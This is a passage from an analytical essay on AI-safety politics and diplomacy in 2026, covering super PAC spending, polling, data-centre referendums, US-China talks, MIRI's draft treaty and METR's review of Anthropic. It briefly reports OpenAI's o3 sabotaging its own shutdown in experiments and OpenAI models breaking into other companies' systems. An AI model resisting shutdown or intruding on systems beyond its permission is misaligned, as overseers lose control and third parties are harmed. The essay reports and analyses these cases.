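Leading the Future copied Fairshake and was meant mainly to make politicians afraid. In 2024 Fairshake spent $40 million to defeat Brown and $10 million against another Senate candidate, Katie Porter. According to The Argument, this probably made many other candidates hesitant to propose rules for crypto. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both AI networks were sending similar signals. Leading the Future warns politicians that it will attack them if they push for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to support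 them if they lead.

If an $8 million campaign against one candidate made each of 200 other legislators one percentage point less likely to sponsor a strict AI bill, the bill would have two fewer sponsors on average, whoever won the race. A change that small would be nearly impossible to detect, but it could matter more than one seat.

But threats work only while politicians believe them. Brown won back a seat in the Senate in 2026, even though more crypto money was spent against him than when he lost in 2024. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million left. The industry's threat probably frightens legislators less than it did in June. Public First's promise looks weaker too, because its best-known champion lost despite roughly $15 million of its help.

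The elections also weren't a vote on AI policy, because the super PACs seldom raised it with voters. Fortune (2026) found that advertising from the AI and crypto groups in the Illinois primaries only occasionally alluded to their industries and mostly promised resistance to President Trump. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, studied more than 300 online advertising campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a candidate in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another AI-funded advertisement recommended a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Voters could not learn either man's views on AI from these advertisements.

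### What voters say they want

Polls about AI itself look very good for advocates. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 1,004 likely voters online, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points (*New Poll*, 2026). Asked to choose between two statements, 77% preferred that AI stay under human control, with people able to stop it, and 11% preferred giving it more independence for the sake of speed and scale. On another question, 69% agreed with banning the development of superintelligence until most scientists think it can be made safe and kept under control, and 9% disagreed. Majorities of both Trump and Harris voters chose the institute's overall vision of AI.

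The institute campaigns for that prohibition, and it wrote the questions. Its statement about superintelligence doesn't cover what a ban would cost or what would happen if China ignored it. People also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, and it is hard to argue against waiting until something is safe. Someone who agreed that superintelligence should wait until it is safe has not endorsed the permanent ban that Sanders proposed, or a pause on systems like today's.

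Another question comes closest to addressing an intelligence explosion, but its wording is even less useful. The institute asked whether AI systems must not be designed to self-replicate, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction, and 76% agreed. Someone worried only about the weapons would probably agree too, so a senator can't tell from the result how many voters want to stop AI from improving AI. A fairer test would randomly split a sample in half, give each half a different version of one question, for example with and without the statement that China would carry on, and compare the answers.

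Question wording probably affects the size of these majorities more than their direction. NBC News, which has no campaign to promote, found in March that 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. That is a smaller majority, and holding that view is a much weaker position than supporting a ban.

### An opinion few people vote on

A politician can safely ignore a view that 69% of voters hold if almost none of them vote on it. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people and found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. After the election, the Republican pollster Cygnal found that AI ranked last among the factors that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

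As a rough calculation, the 1% of voters who decide on AI would be 1,000 people in an electorate of 100,000. If they split in the same proportion as those who agreed and disagreed about superintelligence, 69 to 9, about 885 would choose the stricter candidate and 115 the other. The net gain of 770 votes would change the result only if the stricter candidate would otherwise lose by less than about 0.8 percentage points. This estimate is generous because many people who vote on AI are thinking of something other than superintelligence.

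Voters' opinions on AI can still matter when the issue ranks low in an election. Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Legislators could regulate AI with little fear of angering voters, even if few voters would reward them for it, but they would still face the industry's lobbyists.

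### Data centres or extinction?

On election day, voters decided 41 local contests over data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. Opponents of development won 40. The results were so one-sided that both critics of the technology industry and people who fear superintelligence have tried to claim them.

In *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, Mansoor (2026) described a revolt against "water-sucking, heat-spewing" buildings and the rich men who own them. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) argued that voters want a pause on AI itself and that governments should impose one by targeting chips. Krueger, an AI researcher, founded the campaign group Evitable, so he has a cause to promote.

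Most of the evidence favours the local explanation. The Campaign Legal Center noted a Gallup finding that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. The ballot measures dealt with local development, and people can vote against a data centre without having any opinion about self-improving AI. But Krueger has a point about the mood. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, heard voters who were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. People who feel that way may be easier to recruit to a campaign about human control of AI than their complaints about water suggest.

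Cygnal's 1% seems to conflict with Chow's view, in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026), that anger about data centres helped shape key races. Both could be right, because a voter angry about her electricity bill may blame a data centre for it but tell a pollster that the cost of living drove her vote.

Local victories against data centers reduce existential risk less than they appear to. A company that loses one site can build in the next county or another country, so most single refusals only change where it trains a model. Dozens of refusals might delay construction and make computing power scarcer, which would slow AI research a little. The larger danger for advocates is that legislators will satisfy the public with rules about water and electricity prices, and then consider AI dealt with.

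### Advertising a broader message

The Future of Life Institute has mostly appealed to worries people already have. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a campaign of up to $8 million that began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). Its advertisements are about jobs, children and pride in work. They praise the hands that built America and say that a machine can't teach a son right from wrong. The budget is about a tenth of what the AI super PACs spent, though the campaign promoted a cause rather than candidates.

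In March the institute and dozens of other groups published the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a set of principles on human control, concentrated power, children, liberty and companies' responsibility for harm. Its supporters include Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders. ControlAI, Encode and Public Citizen signed too. The list of organisations is padded with tiny firms, including a sports photography site, so its length is a poor measure of support. The political range of the declaration's well-known supporters matters more, because a strict AI law would need votes from both parties in the Senate.

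A broad coalition is usually vague about what it wants. A teachers' union and a Christian group can both support human control of AI while disagreeing about a pause on training, and most of their members joined for reasons other than AI. If Congress passed strong protections for children using chatbots, many of the declaration's supporters would have much of what they wanted, but the risk from an intelligence explosion would hardly change.

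It's also hard to know whether the advertising works. The institute chose its first five states partly because several were considering AI laws, so a later change in opinion there could have other causes. The institute could learn much more by choosing at random which towns see the advertisements first, then polling people both in those towns and in towns that haven't seen them yet.

### When protest changes votes

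*Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Andreas Madestam, Daniel Shoag and colleagues, used rain as something close to a random experiment on the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Its supporters held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009, and it rained on some of the rallies. Rain keeps people at home but has no obvious effect of its own on how they vote eighteen months later. The study compared places that had the same chance of rain that day, some of which got rain and some of which stayed dry.

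Where the weather was dry, more people came to the rallies, the local movement grew stronger, and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester produced well over one extra Republican vote. Members of Congress from places with large rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards. Rain falls on whole regions at once, so the study has fewer independent comparisons than counties, but it is much better evidence than seeing a policy change after a large march.

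In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests from 1960 to 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Nonviolent protests were especially likely to draw sympathetic news coverage when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. Wasow used rainfall in April 1968 to estimate the effect of the violent protests that followed Martin Luther King Jr.'s assassination. They probably moved 1.5% to 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, enough to decide that year's presidential election.

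Protest changed votes in both studies, but the protesters had advantages that AI campaigners mostly lack. The Tea Party had a major party ready to adopt its demands, and it held rallies in hundreds of places, so many members of Congress had protesters among their own voters. The civil rights movement could show the public an injustice on television. A march outside an AI company in San Francisco puts pressure on only one or two members of Congress, and if it is peaceful it may not make the news. The groups that defeated data centres are better placed to copy the Tea Party because they already have members in many districts, if advocates can interest them in what the data centres are used for.

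These results also come from decisions that legislators made in public. The nuclear freeze campaign filled Central Park but couldn't stop Reagan's new weapons, because the president and the military had more influence over them than any congressional district did. Trump has the same advantage on AI until January 2029. The Democrats who won in November can hold hearings and refuse funding, but a strict law needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow 64-fold between the midterms and the next presidential election.

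## Can private groups help rival states reach an agreement?

Even a strict law in the United States or China would not stop a company in the other country from setting off an intelligence explosion, so the two governments would have to agree on limits. Private groups can't sign treaties for governments, but they can talk to the other side's experts, often years before officials are willing to. Unofficial talks between experts or former officials of rival states are called track-two diplomacy.

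People in unofficial talks can suggest things that officials can't. If a retired American general asks how China would react to foreign inspectors in its data centres, and the Chinese participants are appalled, the US government loses nothing because it hasn't offered anything. Scientists who meet regularly can also work out together what instruments can detect, which leaves diplomats with fewer technical disputes. They can also write proposals in advance, in case leaders suddenly want an agreement and have no time to draft one.

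### Pugwash and the sealed boxes

In July 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences have continued ever since. The Soviet government decided which of its scientists could attend. This made them less independent, but it also meant they could report to people in power when they got home.

Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing the 1963 test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Neither the article's claim nor the prize shows which of these treaties would have failed without the conferences.

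The test ban is the clearest case of an idea passing from Pugwash to a government. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground tests and replace some of the inspections their governments were arguing about. By December, Khrushchev had offered to accept three such stations on Soviet territory. The governments then left underground tests out of the treaty, so they never needed the stations. Norman Cousins, who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev in spring 1963, may have done more than Pugwash to bring about the final agreement.

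Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the treaty on missile defences. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that he saw nothing wrong with defending a country against missiles. American scientists spent years persuading Soviet colleagues that defences would lead each side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives these contacts much of the credit for the Soviet change of mind. But the United States had meanwhile started building its own missile defence, so Soviet leaders had a good reason to want a limit whether or not they accepted the scientists' argument.

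### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration argued that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set out to weaken that argument. In May 1986 the council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to put seismic stations near the main American and Soviet test sites. By July, American seismologists were recording seismic data at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, roughly 200 kilometres from the Soviet site.

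They found that the region's hard rock carried high-frequency waves well, which makes small explosions easier to detect. They also showed that Moscow would let foreigners monitor a sensitive site, which Soviet governments had resisted for decades. That August the House of Representatives voted to stop funding most American tests for a year if the Soviets also refrained from testing, though Congress dropped the plan in October.

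The access was limited. The Soviet Union was not testing when the Americans arrived, and when it resumed testing in February 1987, it made them switch off their instruments during tests.

How much the project influenced governments is still disputed. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at a missile factory, but Gorbachev was already moving towards inspections for his own reasons. The American government also had another objection to a test ban that better seismology could not remove: it wanted to keep testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. The United States stopped testing only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

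A private group would find AI harder to monitor than nuclear tests. A nuclear test can be detected through the ground from hundreds of kilometres away, but someone outside a data centre can measure little except its heat and electricity use. Neither reliably shows whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. A group could still try out inspection methods at a willing company, so that governments would have working methods when they need them.

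### Scientists' talks about AI

The closest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose participants include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing the scientists proposed several red lines, meaning things no AI should ever do or be able to do. One that bears directly on an intelligence explosion was that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

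In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. IDAIS probably had little to do with this, because the Beijing red lines concerned what AI systems can do, not who controls nuclear weapons. A series of talks on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had held since 2019 is more likely to have contributed. The talks dealt with military AI, and their participants included well-connected former officials.

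But the United States had made human control of nuclear launches its own policy in 2022, and American officials had asked China directly to match it. These official efforts are enough to explain the statement without unofficial talks. The talks may have helped Chinese officials understand the request, but no public record shows that they changed anyone's mind. Neither leader had to give up much to make the statement, since neither wanted a machine to make that decision.

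Official talks between the two governments in Geneva in May 2024 showed why preparation might help. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its chip controls.

Unofficial talks can still produce agreed text on narrower subjects. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), which the Nuclear Threat Initiative issued with a Chinese arms control association, calls for cooperation to stop non-state groups from misusing biology. Both governments fear such groups, so this is easier to agree on than limits on their own AI.

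A Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper argues that getting better at building AI safely matters far more for each of the two countries than adopting the same safety rules. It suggests that they share some information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities, and use unofficial talks for the less sensitive parts. Experts could hold these talks without waiting for a treaty, but they need willing participants. By May 2026, it had become increasingly difficult to get senior Western figures to discuss AI directly with China, according to Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*.

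### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Before the first summit, in Beijing in May, American officials said they wanted to see whether the two countries should open a communication channel on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) notes that the leaders signed nothing on AI there.

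The second summit, in Washington in September, achieved more. Trump had just told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. But that same week his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). On 26 September the two governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

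At the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026).

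It is hard to find evidence that private groups influenced any of this. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) described an informal network of dialogues at think tanks and universities in the weeks before the September summit, so private groups had an opportunity to exert influence. Private researchers had also asked for something like the incident channel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, listed AI hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the steps governments could take immediately. But Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, and an official could easily have thought of one for AI without reading the draft.

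Roytburg noticed that Bessent's proposal resembled one that Dario Amodei made to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Bessent may have made his proposal first, since his meeting with He was earlier that week and American officials had been talking about a channel since May. Amodei also runs a company that builds frontier AI, so his success would not count as a private advocate's.

Both governments had their own reasons. OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems that summer, and neither country wants to mistake a runaway AI for an attack by the other. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, both governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue, while their mistrust of each other grows.

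### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham proposed his Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026, warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027.

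The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it is a sensible place to seek an agreement. But its declarations aren't binding, and its members adopt them by consensus, so either country could insist on weaker wording.

ControlAI's supporters had asked Burnham to use the G20 in this way, but his central phrase was already widely used. Xi had promised in September to keep AI "always under human control", and several speakers had told the Security Council much the same the day before. A binding commitment to stop AI from designing its successors would be better evidence of ControlAI's influence, since few governments are asking for that.

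### A treaty ready to sign

The MIRI draft shows what an agreement against superintelligence might require. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They would therefore make the United States and China the first two members of an executive council, each with a veto. A technical body under the council would run the monitoring.

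The draft first limits training by the number of calculations it uses.

| Calculations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it on site, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |

The ban would start at a tenth of the threshold in Sanders's bill, or about a third of the computation the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models above the limit, but nobody could use more than 10^23 calculations to retrain one.

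To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. This threshold follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24, so a hidden cluster just under the threshold would be too slow for a banned training run.

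Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is easier because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. At the data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner had described it accurately. They could also require the cables between chips to be too slow for training a large model but fast enough for running a finished one.

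The draft's most unusual provision would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the hidden cluster could match the two-year run in about 27 days after three years of research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates a sixfold reduction each year, which would shorten the run to about 20 days after only two years. Inspectors would interview researchers and monitor their workplaces, and countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable.

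A country that broke the rules would face sanctions, then sabotage of its computers and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Any country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

### Where the draft is weak

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government wants such a treaty yet. They think spy agencies could find data centres with 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 might be very hard to find. A secret state project or a new kind of AI that needed few chips could defeat the scheme. The monitoring would also give an authoritarian government useful tools.

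The inspection rules would also let the United States or China veto a surprise inspection of itself. A country may request one anywhere, but the executive council has to approve it by consensus. A veto would look suspicious, and each country would still have its satellites and spies, but the treaty would be weakest at checking the two countries that matter most. They are also the hardest to punish, because a threat to bomb data centres is much less believable against a country with nuclear weapons.

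One assumption in the draft is also out of date. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence, so they concentrated on stopping new training. Fifteen months later METR credited AI with much of the doubling in Anthropic's pace. A treaty would now also have to control how existing models are used, which Scher and colleagues say would need more invasive monitoring.

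Governments would also want to know how the limits end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found that none sets out conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Finke proposes a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would work out what must be true before countries can safely raise the limits. Simple conditions are easy to manipulate. If the limits ended after a period without AI accidents, for instance, someone who wanted to keep them could cause one.

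Finke would let a country leave with four months' notice instead of the twelve in MIRI's draft, because builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months. Signatories would then have time to respond if an outsider began catching up. If they couldn't agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it, so a government that wanted to race could refuse to extend it. MIRI's draft could instead keep limits in place after they had stopped being useful, because it has no end date and either of the two leading countries could block a change to them.

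### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, think negotiating at all would be a serious error. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own companies did not. China is also behind, so it gains whenever everyone slows down. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. The secret Soviet germ weapons programme also supports their argument.

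They also think verification can't work, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They would rather deny China chips, chip-making tools and cloud computing while the United States moves as fast as it can. By outside estimates, this advantage would last five to ten years.

MIRI's draft largely avoids the phishing problem because its inspectors would look for large training runs, not judge each use of a model. Dodge and Hochberg reply in effect that computing time can't be inspected or capped either, but their own policy depends on tracking the same chips. They describe restricted chips reaching buyers through false paperwork, and Chinese organisations seeking access through the cloud. If governments can't stop this, denying China chips will fail too. Denial does have one advantage over a treaty, because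 partial success still helps. Keeping half the chips out would slow China down, whereas one hidden project might defeat a ban on superintelligence.

Dodge and Hochberg's case for speed is weaker than their case against trusting China. They report that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 experimental runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow it. In layman's terms, they say, AI is developing "a mind of its own." Yet they want the United States to build more powerful systems as quickly as possible. Salamon's point about arms races also applies to treaties. Cheating would help China only if it could control what it built, so a Chinese leader who feared superintelligence would have little reason to cheat.

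The draft also faces the problem that Greenwood found in nuclear history, which is that agreements hardly ever stopped a government from building a technology it wanted and was able to build. Better verification would not solve this unless both governments first stopped wanting superintelligence.

### Treaties without the great powers

Some campaigns have gone ahead without the most powerful states. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. When talks that required consensus produced only weak rules, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and 122 signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty still worked fairly well, because each country that gave up mines made some people safer whatever the others did. The number of countries producing mines fell from more than 50 to about a dozen.

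The Mine Ban Treaty's limits became clearer after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they wanted mines to defend themselves against Russia, which had never signed it.

Campaigners took the same approach to nuclear weapons, and in 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning them completely. By 2026 the treaty had 95 signatories, according to Finke, but none of them had nuclear weapons. The treaty has not eliminated any weapons, though it may make them less respectable.

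The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has sought a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013. Governments have discussed the subject at the UN since 2014 under rules that let any participating country block an agreement, and Russia, India and the United States have all resisted a binding treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, voted 166 to 3 for a resolution supporting further talks. The negotiating group had until the end of 2026 to produce a list of elements for a possible agreement, which governments would still have to negotiate.

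A superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would be much less useful than the landmine ban. Suppose those two countries account for 95% of the risk, and every other country signs a treaty that removes 80% of the rest. Total risk would fall by only 4%. Two smaller countries, the Netherlands and Taiwan, are home to ASML and TSMC, and together they could slow AI everywhere by refusing to supply anyone. But Taiwan relies on American support against China, so it is very unlikely to cut off American companies.

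### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025 the French Center for AI Safety and two partner organisations released the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the opening of the UN General Assembly's main week. They asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates and former leaders of Ireland and Italy. Bengio presented the call to the Security Council that week.

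The organisers wrote about losing meaningful human control and left out the word "extinction", because they believed it would have stopped most heads of state and organisations from signing. They didn't insist on any particular red line, but one of their examples, a ban on AI systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, came from the IDAIS scientists' work in Beijing. The unofficial talks therefore supplied text to another campaign, though not to a government.

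One reader of the announcement pointed out that a company could satisfy the rule in that example by having an employee approve every improvement its AI suggested, which would hardly slow an intelligence explosion.

The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them further at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. The Geneva meeting took place, and the UN invited all 193 member states, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But by early December, governments had not announced the kind of agreement the call demanded. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing does not prohibit anything, and the guardrails from Shenzhen have no published content.

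The red lines campaign allowed 15 months to reach an enforceable agreement, which was probably never realistic. Canada's landmine treaty took 14 months from invitation to signature, even though it covered a weapon everyone understood and did not include the United States, Russia or China. A red lines agreement would have to include at least two of those three countries.

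## What can insiders and independent researchers do?

Treaties and laws need many people to agree, but a few people can do other useful work on their own. An engineer can take a government job or warn the public about an employer. Two or three researchers can measure how much AI speeds up a company's research, and a single researcher can write a plan that officials use years later. Some of these people work for governments or AI companies, so they aren't private advocates, but advocates can recruit them, pay for their work and defend them when they get into trouble.

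### Taking a job in government

AI safety researchers who join a government can design its tests and tell ministers when a company's claim is wrong. Paul Christiano, who predicted in 2013 that governments would grow more concerned as human-level AI approached, became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Its British counterpart hired Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, to lead its research.

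The influence of government insiders depends on who is in charge. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and promised that its standards would not hold innovators back. A year later Trump created a voluntary review of frontier models, which only works if the government still employs people who can test the models.

Fellowship schemes also place experts in government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to work in Congress since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, does the same for specialists in AI and other new technologies. If the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI, as Jason Green-Lowe estimated, a fellow who spends 2,000 hours on it gives it as much time as at least 4,000 aides do in a year.

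It is hard to tell what effect the fellows have. An office that asks for an AI specialist probably meant to work on AI anyway, so comparing it with other offices would overstate the fellow's effect. If more offices want fellows than a program can supply, the program could assign fellows by lottery and compare what the offices with and without them do. Funding can also damage a fellow's credibility, because colleagues who see the fellow as a donor's representative may be hard to persuade. In 2023 Politico reported that Horizon's main funder, Open Philanthropy, had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

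### Employees who speak out

On 28 July 2026, staff of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They also said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

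Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. They were not asking any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wanted companies and countries to coordinate to slow it.

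Officials can't easily dismiss these signatories as ignorant of the technology. But several of them direct the race they were warning about, and asking Washington to develop tools requires no sacrifice from their companies today. Their request also came just after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave officials another reason to pay attention.

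By early December, Washington had not publicly started the effort they wanted. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September and signed the White House accord later that month. The accord provides for auditors but includes no way to slow the whole industry. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

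Companies responded more than the government did. In early September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned, warning of existential risk, and the resignation went viral. Amodei then called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused training of its most capable models. The resignation may have made it harder for Amodei to stay silent, but he had already signed the July statement, and companies were disclosing new break-ins by their AI agents that same month.

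Employees can risk a lot of money by speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, which put nearly $2 million of his shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter demanding a right to warn the public. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower laws had not helped them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the dangers they feared did not involve illegal acts.

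California's SB 53 closed part of this gap in January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents when they report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's work poses a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

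Most other staff don't get this protection, and it doesn't cover talking to a newspaper. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said it fired her because she had committed sex discrimination, which she denies. The protection might not have helped her, because harm to children from a chatbot, though serious, usually isn't the kind of catastrophe SB 53 describes. Proposals for a federal law were still before Congress in August.

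### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator can publish what an employee would risk a career to reveal, if the company agrees to give the evaluator access. METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic is the fullest example. METR sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

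METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, based partly on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did earlier (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. At face value, that means Anthropic's pace would have risen only to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help (1 plus a fifth of 0.9).

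METR's staff could also compare what Anthropic said in private with what it told the public. In August the company announced that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

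METR may have affected when Anthropic announced, five days later, that it had met its threshold, but the company gave other reasons. The assessment clearly gave politicians something to act on. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full text.

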